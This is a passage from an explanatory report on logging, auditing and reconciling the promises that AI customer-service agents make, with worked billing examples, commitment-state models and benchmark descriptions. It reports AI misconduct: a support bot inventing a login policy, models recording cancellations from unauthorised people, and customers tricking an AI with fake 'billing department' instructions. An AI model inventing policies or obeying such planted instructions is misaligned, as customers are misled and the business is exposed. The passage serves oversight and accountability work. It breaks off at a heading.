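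Appointments don't help a company that is short of staff every day. If customers make 200 requests a day and staff can make only 160 calls, then after the fourth day the supplier would have no appointments left within one business day. A rule that detects this seems reasonable, because the supplier can foresee the shortage and customers can't.

A company can also meet the time limits cheaply by hiring people who answer quickly but can't decide anything. CalChamber asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would be enough, or only one able to resolve the problem. The enacted definition covers anyone who provides direct customer service or support for the business, but doesn't mention authority to resolve problems. The supplier could therefore connect the payment-plan customer to an agent within ten minutes, as the law requires, but the agent might have no power to set the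 memo aside.

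## Recording what the AI has promised

Suppose the late-fee customer calls on Wednesday to ask when her callback will come. The employee who answers needs to find out quickly what the AI told her. The supplier probably keeps a transcript of the chat and a log of the AI's tool calls, but promises are hard to find in either. A commitment log has a separate entry for each promise the AI made on the supplier's behalf.

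### Three records of one conversation

| What the employee wants to know | Transcript | Log of tool calls | Commitment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the AI's exact words? | Yes | No | Only the words of the promise |
| Did the billing software remove the fee? | No | Yes | Through a link to the tool call |
| Which promises fall due this Friday? | Only by reading every chat | No | Yes |
| Has anyone called her? | No | No | Only if someone records the call there |

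A plain list of tool calls also doesn't show which message led to which call. The event graph in Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE would show this, but an employee would still have to read the AI's messages to find any promises.

The commitment log leaves out the rest of the conversation, which may explain why the customer agreed to wait, and it can't show a promise that nobody entered.

The supplier also has to decide what counts as a promise. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark built on company records, includes questions such as which commitments from a project's planning stage were still open at a given minute. It counts only promises of a specific deliverable that someone can check, and excludes promises merely to communicate. A help desk can't use that exclusion, because it would leave out promises to call people back.

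### What goes into a record

Suppose the customer wrote to the AI on Monday, March 20, the waiver went through, and billing's queue accepted her case. The AI's one sentence then needs two records:

| Field | The callback | The waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "a billing specialist will call you by Friday" | "I've waived your fee" |
| User | Account 20817 | Account 20817 |
| Action owed | A billing specialist telephones her about the fee | The $40 fee on the March 3 bill stays off her account |
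| Conditions | None | None |
| Deadline | Friday, March 24, 5 p.m. | No end date |
| Responsible team | Billing callbacks | Billing |
| Policy version | None: no published rule on callback times | Late-fee rule, January edition |
| Model version | Front end, release 14 | Front end, release 14 |
| Linked tool call | Ticket, accepted 2:06 p.m. | Waiver, succeeded 2:05 p.m. |
| Case number | C-5512 | C-5512 |

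"I've waived your fee" is a report of something already done, so strictly it needs no entry in the record of promises. But if the supplier accepts that it also owes it to the customer to keep the fee waived, an entry gives the specialist a reason not to restore the fee later.

The record includes both the AI's exact words and the supplier's interpretation of them, because the interpretation may be wrong. For example, "by Friday" could mean by 5 p.m. on Friday or by the end of Thursday, and in a dispute the customer is entitled to argue for the earlier time.

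The version fields help when an error affects many people. If release 14 turns out to invent callback deadlines, staff can list every promise it made. If the AI applied an outdated rule, staff can use the policy version to find the customers it misinformed. An empty field can also be a warning, as when a promised callback has no linked tool call to back it up.

### How a commitment changes state

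The supplier needs to know whether each promise is still open. Researchers who study software agents worked out the possible states long ago. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, distinguish two forms:

- CC(x, y, p, q): if p happens, x will owe y the result q.
- C(x, y, q): x owes y the result q now.

Suppose the AI offers to remove a late fee if the customer sets up automatic payments within ten days. Unlike the callback, which was active from the start, this commitment is conditional. Here p is setting up the payments and q is removing the fee. When she sets up the payments, the conditional commitment ends and an active one begins.

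The following table combines Yolum and Singh's operations with the life cycle from Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith's *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (2019).

| State before | Event | State after |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI makes an offer with a condition | Conditional |
| None | The AI makes a promise without a condition | Active |
| Conditional | The customer meets the condition | Active |
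| Conditional | The time for meeting the condition runs out | Expired |
| Conditional | The supplier withdraws the offer | Canceled |
| Conditional or active | The supplier does what it promised | Fulfilled |
| Active | The deadline passes, or the supplier withdraws | Violated |
| Conditional or active | The customer gives up her claim | Released |
| Conditional or active | Another party takes over the promise | Delegated, and a new commitment begins |

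(Telang and colleagues use "detached" for what the table calls active, and they put canceled and released commitments in a single state, "terminated".)

The supplier can withdraw an offer without breaking a promise only until the customer meets the condition. If billing is short of staff on Thursday and cancels the callback, the log should show a violation. Yolum and Singh note that a debtor who cancels a commitment usually creates another to compensate. If billing promises a call on Monday and a $10 credit instead, the new record should link to the old one so that the supplier's figures still include the delay.

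In Singh's original scheme, a release is neither a success nor a failure. If the customer says she no longer needs a promised call, the supplier should leave that promise out when it calculates the share of promises it kept.

Moving the case from one billing team to another changes only the responsible team, because the supplier still owes the call. Delegation happens when a different organization, such as an outside call center, takes over the commitment. In Yolum and Singh's version, the new debtor replaces the old one. Singh (2019) adds, in his *Service-Oriented Computing* lecture slides, that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. That rule is better for customers, who had no say in the supplier's choice of contractor.

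The institution has to decide separately what counts as proof that a promise was fulfilled. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines nine statuses for commitments between AI agents. An agent's report that it has finished doesn't change the status. The commitment counts as discharged only when whoever delegated the work has verified the evidence. The supplier could likewise require a telephone record of an answered call before marking the callback as fulfilled, since a specialist can close a ticket without calling anyone.

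### Letting the database work out the state

If staff have to mark each broken promise by hand, they will miss some. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, avoid this by calculating the state from dated business records. Their language turns each type of commitment into database queries. The automatic-payments offer might look like this, with times in days:

```
commitment FeeRemoval supplierID to customerID
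create     Offer
detach     AutoPay   [ , Offer + 10]
discharge  FeeWaived [ , AutoPay + 5]
```

The customer must set up automatic payments within ten days of the offer, and the supplier must then remove the fee within five days. If the AI made the offer on March 20, a query on April 10 would give these results:

| Automatic payments | Fee removed | State |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Expired |
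| March 25 | March 28 | Fulfilled |
| March 25 | Never | Violated |

The fee remains in both the expired and the violated case, but the supplier broke its promise only in the violated one. Each event also needs an identifier that ties it to a particular offer. Otherwise, removing February's fee might seem to fulfill the promise about March's.

### Who may release the supplier from a promise

Suppose the customer's husband writes to the AI that there's no need to call. If the AI updates the log itself, it may record that she released the institution from its promise to call, even though she didn't.

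Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied the release of an AI's promises in a simulated company chat. A worker asked the AI to do something once a condition held, such as book a room when the agenda was final, and the AI promised to do it. Later the worker, a colleague, a manager or a bot canceled the request. Under the researchers' rule, only the person to whom the AI owes the promise can release the AI from it, unless that person or the operator's policy authorizes someone else, so nobody can do it on rank alone.

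The researchers then gave five models a ledger, with one tool for adding promises and another for updating their status. They put the rule about who may release a promise in a separate paragraph of the prompt.

| Model | Carried out a properly released promise: no ledger | With ledger | Recorded an invalid release: ledger alone | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 67% | 46% |
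| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 77% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 84% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 85% | 68% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

The ledger mostly stopped models from forgetting valid cancellations. But without the rule, they also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel. The rule almost eliminated this error in two models but barely reduced it in Llama.

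An incomplete record can also do harm. When Gemma was instead shown a note that said whom it owed the promise to but gave no status, it carried out released promises 74% of the time, up from 53%. The note still listed the promise as open after the worker had canceled it.

These were scripted conversations among colleagues, so the rates may not carry over to customer service. Still, the supplier has little reason to leave the decision to the model, because the supplier's own software can check who is logged in and accept a release only from the account holder or someone she has authorized. The log can also record who made each change.

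### Two ways to fill the log

The most reliable way to fill the log is to let the AI make promises only through a tool that writes the record. The AI supplies the action and the time. The tool adds the account, the policy version and the model version, and confirms that billing's queue has accepted the case. It then returns a finished sentence for the AI to send: "A billing specialist will call you by 5 p.m. on Friday, March 24. Your reference is C-5512."

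The alternative is to let the AI write freely and have a detector extract promises from its replies afterward. This works with an existing chatbot and with old transcripts, but the detector will miss some promises. When Tang and colleagues compared their detector with human labels, it found a commitment in 69% of the replies that contained one. If that rate carried over to the supplier, then of 1,000 replies containing commitments:

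- 1,000 × 0.69 = 690 would get an entry
- 1,000 × 0.31 = 310 would go unrecorded

The detector found only 69% of promises, while the full checker caught 92% of failures. Many of the promises the detector missed were presumably ones the AI could keep. Missing those hardly matters to someone counting failures, but the supplier's staff need an entry for each of them. The detector could also find less than 69% on live traffic, because half the labeled replies came from those the system had already flagged. False alarms are a smaller problem, since 94% of the replies in which the detector found a promise did contain one.

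A promise tool also misses some promises, because the model can write one without calling the tool. With a ticketing tool, Tang and colleagues' small models failed to make the necessary call for 2.3% of feasible promises, or 23 in 1,000. If the supplier also ran the detector on every reply, and it missed these promises at its usual rate, both methods would miss about 7 of the 23. The supplier should therefore use the tool to fill the log and the detector to find promises that bypassed it.

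### Detecting changes to the log

If the supplier misses the Friday deadline, someone in billing might be tempted to change it to the following Friday. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different code. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, each row of the audit log stores the hash of the row before it as well as its own:

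hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. With invented codes, cut to four characters, part of the supplier's log could look like this:

| Row | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Call account 20817 by March 24 | 7c02 | e91b |
| 42 | Billing accepts case C-5512 | e91b | 30fa |
| 43 | Specialist restores $40 fee | 30fa | b6d4 |

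If someone changes March 24 to March 31, the hash of row 41 is no longer e91b. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch. It will also detect if someone deletes row 42, because that leaves a gap in the row numbers.

An administrator who controls the whole database could change row 41 and recalculate every later hash. To catch this, the supplier has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If the outside party's hash for row 43 is b6d4 and the database now has a different one, someone has rewritten the log.

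*NovaFabric* (2026), which seals records of AI agents' work, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's method of time-stamping documents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes this but advises keeping sensitive records themselves off the blockchain. It lists trusted time-stamping services as an alternative, and one of those would probably be enough when only $40 fees are at stake.

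A hash chain can't show that the log is complete, because every hash will still match if the AI's promise never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For the supplier, the equivalent would be the chat delivery service's own copy of each message and the telephone company's record of each call.

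### The customer's copy and the staff's view

The customer can hold an outside record too. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot, but customers shouldn't have to remember to take one. As soon as the AI makes a promise, the supplier can email the customer the exact words, the deadline and the case number. If the email also includes the record's hash, anyone can later check whether the customer's copy matches the supplier's log.

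Her copy also has to stay current. Telang and colleagues assume for simplicity that debtor and creditor always see a commitment in the same state. But if billing moves the call to Monday and changes only its own log, she will still be waiting on Friday. She should therefore get a message whenever the commitment changes state.

Billing staff need to see open commitments on the screen where they handle the account, because a specialist about to restore a fee won't think to search a separate system. They should be able to add events, such as an answered call, but not edit earlier ones. They rarely need the full transcript. The customer may have told the AI that she lost her job or is ill, and a specialist can return her call without reading that.

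The supplier can delete transcripts sooner than commitment records. It should keep each commitment record at least until the promise is closed and the customer can no longer bring a claim over it.

aiAuthZ can erase personal data without deleting a row, since a deletion would break the hash chain. It encrypts the sensitive content and calculates each row's hash from a digest (a separate hash of the content) instead of the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the program clears the encrypted content and leaves the row in place. Auditors can still verify the chain, but nobody can recover the content from the log.

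One weakness is that an outsider might guess a short, predictable sentence and confirm the guess by hashing it. The institution can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the content before calculating the digest, and erasing that value later.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement now applies from these dates:

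- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits
- August 2, 2028, for the high-risk systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as machinery and medical devices

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organizations that use these systems) have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that EU financial services law already requires.

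A chatbot that waives late fees probably isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't apply to its supplier. A public agency whose AI helps decide who gets benefits would have to comply, but could do so without a commitment log. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, and those minimums don't include promises to users.

Financial firms have older and stricter duties. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about client orders and keep the records for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit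 trail that lets them re-create the original.

These rules cover a firm's messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, but they don't require the firm to list the promises those messages contain. A broker could keep every chat for the required period and still have no list of the callbacks it promised for Friday.

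## Reconciling promises with what was done

Reconciliation is a bookkeeping term. A business keeps a record of the money it pays and receives, and its bank keeps another. A bookkeeper regularly compares the two and explains every difference. Some differences come from timing, such as when a check has been written but not yet cashed. Others come from mistakes or from entries that only one side has made, such as a bank charge.

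An institution can compare its commitment log with its system of record in the same way. A callback due next week is only a timing difference. But when billing restores the $40 late fee to the payment-plan customer's account on Thursday, the records conflict, because the log contains a commitment to keep it off.

### From mismatch to correction

The supplier can run the comparison every evening. In her case it would go like this:

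1. Match each commitment to the entry that would fulfill it. A program follows the linked tool call to her account and finds the fee there again.
2. Classify the mismatch. Staff have reversed something that the AI reported as done.
3. Assign one named person to settle it, preferably not the specialist who restored the fee.
4. Decide what the customer gets. The published rule entitles her to the waiver, so the fee comes off again.
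5. Tell the customer what happened before her next bill arrives.
6. Correct the source. The supplier publishes the exclusion for payment plans or withdraws the memo.

Institutions probably skip the last step most often, because the customer is satisfied by then. But if the memo stays in force, billing will restore the next customer's fee too.

The program should check whether the credit was issued rather than rely on a success message from the billing software. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message alone does not prove that a request had no effect. The credit may have gone through even though the reply was lost. If the program then tries again, the customer may get $80. Even if the supplier keeps a careful list of its own requests, an outside payment company can still pay twice unless its software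 recognizes a repeated request.

A waiver also needs more than one check because staff can reverse it weeks later. The supplier could check again after each of the next two bills.

### A day with 70 exceptions

Suppose 1,000 commitments fall due on one Friday. The program matches 930 of them and leaves 70 exceptions for people to settle.

| Result | Number | What the records show | What staff do first |
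|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 930 | The supplier did what the AI promised | Nothing |
| Overdue | 40 | A case is open, but nobody acted in time | Do it now, or agree a new time with the customer |
| Contrary to policy | 20 | Staff refused or reversed the action because of a rule | Check which rule, then decide |
| No case opened | 10 | The log contains a promise, but no queue has the case | Open a case and find out why there was none |

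The supplier kept 930 of its 1,000 logged promises, or 93%. If another 50 promises were never logged and never kept, the true figure is 930 out of 1,050, or 89%.

A missing case is visible within minutes of the promise, so a separate check on new entries would have given staff several days before Friday to act on the 10 promises with no case. The 40 overdue promises may all be callbacks. If so, the remedy is more staff or later appointments, and changing the AI's wording one conversation at a time won't help.

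Suppose the 20 promises contrary to policy fall into two groups. In 12 cases, because of the memo, billing restored the fees of payment-plan customers. The published rule offers those customers the waiver, so the supplier should reinstate it. In the other eight, the AI told customers "I've waived your fee" although they had already had a waiver that year and the gate had blocked another. Only these eight promises conflict with the published rule, and someone has to decide whether to keep them.

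### Undoing what has already happened

Sometimes the AI has both made a forbidden promise and acted on it. Suppose the billing system filed a customer's October waiver under the wrong account, so the gate allowed a second waiver. The AI credited $40, lowered Friday's automatic payment from $160 to $120, and emailed a corrected bill.

A database can cancel a short transaction without leaving a trace. This works poorly for long processes, because other people and programs act on the early steps before the last one finishes. Database researchers developed the saga for these processes, and *POLAR* (2026) credits it to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction, a new action that reverses its effects. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating transactions in reverse order.

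| Original step | Compensating transaction | Order of undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit $40 | Charge the $40 again | Third |
| Lower the payment to $120 | Raise it to $160 | Second |
| Email the corrected bill | Email an explanation and the right amount | First |

The order matters because if the supplier charged the $40 first and the automatic payment ran before anyone increased it, the customer would be $40 short through no fault of her own, and the system might charge her another late fee. Sending the email first also gives her notice before any money moves.

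Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built this kind of recovery for AI agents. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to work out how the steps depended on each other and undoes the completed ones, taking details such as a booking reference from the original result. In their example, an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so the software cancels the bookings. On two benchmarks, one of them τ²-bench, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better on complex problems than recovery planned by a language model, in both time and text processed.

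The software treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a matching way to undo them. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it would be dangerous for a help desk, because the action with no matching undo may well be the hardest to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind. The supplier can fully reverse a credit. It can correct an email, but the customer will still have read the original. If the AI has told her landlord about her debts, no later action restores her privacy. Few systems for AI agents offer any reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

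Compensating transactions also don't cover what the customer did in the meantime. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on an apartment before starting the application. The letting agency's AI then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy, but the user never got that choice. Bhatia and Neuman want agents to receive permission for an action only together with its compensating action. That wouldn't recover a deposit the agency is entitled to keep, which is a good reason to ask the user before paying it.

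### Four ways to settle a forbidden promise

In the eight cases where the AI announced a second waiver, the supplier has four options:

| Option | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Honor the promise | The $40 fee stays off |
| Honor it in part | For example, half the fee comes off |
| Compensate for reliance | The fee stands, but the supplier pays for any loss she suffered by believing the AI |
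| Withdraw the promise with notice | The fee stands, and the supplier tells her before she has acted on the AI's words |

Honoring a promise in part makes most sense when the policy allows part of what the AI promised. If the AI offers to refund six months of a charge and the rule allows three, the supplier owes three months anyway and only has to decide whether to refund the other three. Splitting a $40 fee evenly is harder to justify, because no rule or loss corresponds to $20.

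Ombudsmen, who settle disputes between customers and companies, tend to consider whether the customer relied on what the company said. Financial Ombudsman Service Australia's *The FOS Approach to Misleading Conduct* (2015) says the service compensates people for losses they suffered by relying on a false statement, and may award less if they took no reasonable care to protect themselves. The tribunal that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake also awarded damages for reliance.

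Promptly correcting a wrong answer can reduce the compensation an institution owes. In a British case, the broker Wise One gave a couple the wrong figures for a mortgage and apologized a week later. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service awarded them £100 for distress and inconvenience. It did not make the broker cover the higher cost of the mortgage they eventually took, because they had no reason to delay looking elsewhere once they knew the figures were wrong.

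The Australian financial regulator, ASIC (2022), tells firms to return consumers as closely as possible to the position they would otherwise have been in. For the 40 overdue promises, this means doing what the AI promised, because the institution's failure was that it didn't do so. For the eight second waivers, the failure was the AI's statement. Without it, those customers would have known they owed $40, so the principle supports compensating them for any loss caused by relying on the statement but doesn't by itself require the waiver.

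### Should mistaken promises be honored by default?

There is still a case for going further and keeping mistaken promises unless the institution has a specific reason not to. It has four premises:

1. The AI made the promise in the institution's name, and the user had no good reason to doubt it.
2. The user may have acted on it in ways that the institution can't see and the user can't prove.
3. When little money is involved, investigating costs about as much as keeping the promise.
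4. An institution that can withdraw its mistakes for free has little reason to prevent them.

The first premise is true of most customers who ask an ordinary question about a bill.

The second premise depends on how much time has passed. A customer who thinks she has an extra $40 may spend it or turn down a rival supplier's offer, and she is unlikely to keep evidence of either. An hour after the chat, she probably hasn't acted on the promise, so the premise is a weak reason to honor one that the supplier corrects the same day.

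Premise three rests on comparing the cost of reviewing a promise with the amount promised. If a staff member who costs $50 an hour spends half an hour on a case, the supplier spends $25 to decide whether to honor a $40 promise. It would be absurd to spend the same half hour on a $5 promise, or to pay out $5,000 to avoid a review.

The fourth premise is plausible, though it rests more on reasoning than on data. Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that if automatic recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers will put less effort into checking actions beforehand. A supplier has this kind of recovery if it can reverse any mistaken waiver with one more transaction. If it has to honor the waivers instead, the manager who runs the AI sees how much they cost.

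Together, the premises make a good case for keeping small promises and for keeping larger ones that people have acted on. They don't support keeping a large promise that the institution corrects before anyone relies on it.

The law can prohibit an institution from honoring a promise, as it did with Charles Richmond's federal pension. Some companies face similar limits. A regulated utility, for example, may have to charge every customer the approved rate. Even when the law forbids payment, an institution can usually still apologize, extend a deadline or cancel a penalty that its own advice caused.

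Honoring an AI's mistakes can also be unfair to people who got the right answer, just as paying Richmond would have been unfair to a pensioner who had earned as much but asked nobody for advice. The unfairness is hardest to defend when the customer hasn't acted on the mistake, because then only luck separates her from someone the AI correctly refused. The unfairness is worse when the AI has promised something scarce, such as Thursday's last appointment, because honoring the promise takes it from another customer.

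Some users deliberately coax the AI into making a promise, in which case the first premise does not hold. A trick, such as fake instructions from "the billing department", is usually visible in the transcript. But politely asking for a second waiver is not a trick, and an institution that treats persistence as fraud will punish many honest customers.

A finance director would object to the cost at scale. Eight second waivers a day cost $320, or $80,000 over 250 working days. If the AI announced the same waiver to 50,000 customers, honoring it would cost $2 million. The supplier can avoid much of that difference by reconciling daily, which finds the error when only eight people have heard it. Promptly telling customers who have not yet acted on the offer that it is withdrawn is fair, though less generous than honoring it, and costs far less. If the default allowed no withdrawal, a single mistaken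 promise could bankrupt a small firm.

### A rule for deciding

These arguments lead to a rule with four inputs: legality, fault, amount and reliance. Law and fault come first because they can settle a case whatever the sum:

- If the law forbids the payment, the institution doesn't make it, but gives whatever other relief the law allows.
- If the user knew, or plainly should have known, that the promise was a mistake, the institution withdraws it.
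- If the institution already knew about the error and left the AI running, it keeps the promise. Otherwise it could ignore known errors at no cost.

In the remaining cases, let *A* be the cost of keeping the promise, *R* the loss the user will suffer from relying on it if the institution doesn't keep it, and *C* the cost of investigating and handling the case. Keeping the promise costs *A*. Breaking it and compensating the user costs *R* + *C*. The institution should therefore keep the promise when:

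A ≤ R + C

The user doesn't lose by this, because she gets what she expected when she acted. If *A* is larger, the institution pays *R*, or withdraws the promise with notice if *R* is zero. With *C* at $25, some invented cases come out like this:

| Promise | A | R | R + C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 credit, no known reliance | $20 | $0 | $25 | Keep it |
| $40 waiver, for which the customer gave up a rival's $30 bonus | $40 | $30 | $55 | Keep it |
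| $40 waiver, corrected the same day | $40 | $0 | $25 | Withdraw with notice |
| $600 toward a heat pump, after which the customer paid $150 for a survey | $600 | $150 | $175 | Pay $150 |

A promise kept late can still leave the user with losses, such as a bank charge or a second late fee. The institution should always cover these, though it may pay less where the user was careless, as the Australian ombudsman does.

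Small changes in *C* can reverse the result. If one in three customers who lose a waiver complains, and each complaint costs $60 to handle, *C* rises by $20 to $45. The supplier should then let the $40 waiver stand even if nobody has relied on it. The rule also depends on an honest estimate of *R*, which the institution has an interest in setting low. Under the principles that the law firm Corrs summarizes from ASIC's guidance, the customer would get the benefit of the doubt when records are missing.

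### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, invented a login policy. The company handled the error largely in public. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces the statement on Reddit in which cofounder Michael Truell wrote "We have no such policy", told users they were free to use Cursor on several machines, and said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

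He added on the forum Hacker News that the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labeled AI replies to support emails. The logouts apparently came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and the company fixed it.

The bot had taken something away from customers rather than offered them too much, so there was no promise to honor. Correcting the statement, refunding the developer and repairing the fault were sensible responses. The label is a weaker response, because customers can learn from it that an AI wrote the email but not whether the policy in the email exists.

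Replies on Cursor's own forum do not fully match the denial. One in the thread *Auto logout frequently*, written as if for the company, attributes the logouts to unintended side effects but accepts that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". When v-machine asked about the policy in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, the answers said that several computers were allowed but that using them simultaneously might count as misuse. Truell may have meant only that customers could install Cursor on more than one machine. Even so, the three statements together left the rule unclear, both for a customer reading them and for a support bot drawing on them.

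The bot gave its false explanation to several customers, according to a New York Times extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Fortune mentions reports of canceled subscriptions. A public post reaches only people who see it, and Truell's statements don't mention any search for customers who had received the same email and left.

### Finding everyone else who heard the same thing

Under the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that finds a recurring problem should consider customers who may have lost out but haven't complained, and where appropriate give them redress or a proper chance to get it. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) gives the example of an investment provider that looked into one complaint. The provider found that it had not properly checked client assets and that many other customers had lost money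 as a result. It then worked out how many, and what it would take to put things right.

Some searches end without payments. Another firm in the guidance noticed a surge of complaints on a single day and traced it to a system change that had briefly locked customers out of their accounts. Nobody had suffered tangible harm, so the firm took no further action.

The energy supplier isn't a financial firm, but it can treat each exception in the same way. Whom it looks for depends on the cause:

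| Cause of the exception | Who else may be affected | Where to search |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated page in the document store | Everyone the AI answered from that page | Policy versions in the log, and transcripts |
| A model release that invents deadlines | Everyone who received a deadline from that release | Model versions in the log |
| The staff memo | Everyone whose waiver billing refused or reversed | Billing records |

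The commitment log is not enough for the first search. If the AI wrongly told a customer that she was too late for a waiver, it promised her nothing, so the log has no entry for her. She probably paid the $40 and never complained. To find her, the supplier has to search the transcripts for every wording of the false statement and have someone read a sample of the conversations the search didn't flag.

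The search for people affected by the memo has to include customers who never used the AI. Suppose that over the past year, because of the memo, billing reversed 150 of the AI's waivers and refused waivers to another 400 payment-plan customers who telephoned. All 550 met the published conditions. The supplier owes them $40 each, or $22,000 in total, plus any further charges that resulted from the fees. ASIC advises firms to minimize what affected consumers have to do. The supplier already knows the accounts and the amounts, so it can credit all 550 without asking anyone to apply.

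## Testing consistency before launch

Daily reconciliation finds a broken promise only after a customer has heard it. The energy supplier can find many of the same conflicts before launch by estimating how often its staff would stand behind what the AI says:

consistency = consequential statements that the back office would honor ÷ consequential statements tested

A statement is consequential if a customer could reasonably act on it. This includes promises, reports of completed actions and explanations of what a rule allows. It also includes refusals, because a customer who is told "no" may pay a fee that staff would have waived. Staff have to judge each statement from the same facts the AI had, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect a difference in information.

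Answer accuracy compares the AI's words with the published rule, and task completion compares the account with the result the customer should have got. Both can differ from consistency:

| What the AI does | Accurate? | Task completed? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waives the fee for the payment-plan customer | Yes | Yes | No, because billing restores the fee |
| Refuses her, as the staff memo requires | No | No | Yes |
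| Promises an eligible customer a waiver but never posts it | Yes | No | Yes, if staff would post it when asked |

In the second row, the AI and the staff agree only because both break the published rule, so the supplier should report accuracy as well as consistency. It should also report how often the AI gives a definite answer, because an AI that told everyone to call billing would never contradict the staff.

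### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

The best-known tests of customer-service agents measure task completion. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a written policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer from hidden instructions. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instructions tell her to choose whichever saves more money, but to ask for both amounts. The score multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

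score = r_action × r_output

The agent gets 1 for r_action if the bottle's return is the only change to the database, and 1 for r_output if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions so that each task would have only one right outcome.

Barres and colleagues added a telecom desk to τ²-bench in which the customer has tools too, because someone with no mobile data may have to change a setting on their own phone. Each problem comes with code that creates it (by turning on airplane mode, for example), code that solves it, and a check that the service works afterward. A program combined these problems into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

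The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% (12% critical) for the simulated customer in retail and 16% (6% critical) in telecom. Some of the failures counted against an agent therefore probably start with the simulated customer.

### Succeeding every time

An institution answers the same question for thousands of people, so it needs to know whether its AI gets a task right repeatedly. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task. If the agent makes *n* attempts and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate is:

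pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose the AI gets a case right in 9 of 10 attempts. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten attempts, and 126 of them leave out the failed one, so the estimated chance that the AI gets that case right in all four attempts is 126 ÷ 210, or 60%.

If an agent really has a 90% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of four successes is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice, agents do better than this calculation suggests, because they reliably succeed at some tasks and reliably fail at others. The unguarded GPT 5.4 runs by Kang and colleagues show the difference:

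| Desk | Average success in one attempt | Tasks completed in all four | Prediction if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| Telecom | 38% | 19% | 2% |

When failures cluster in this way, the same kind of customer keeps getting the wrong answer. That is bad for those customers, but the supplier can find and fix such errors much more easily than random ones.

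Repeating a test does not reveal the staff memo, though. The AI could grant the payment-plan customer's waiver in all 20 attempts, and billing would still reverse each one.

### Current scores

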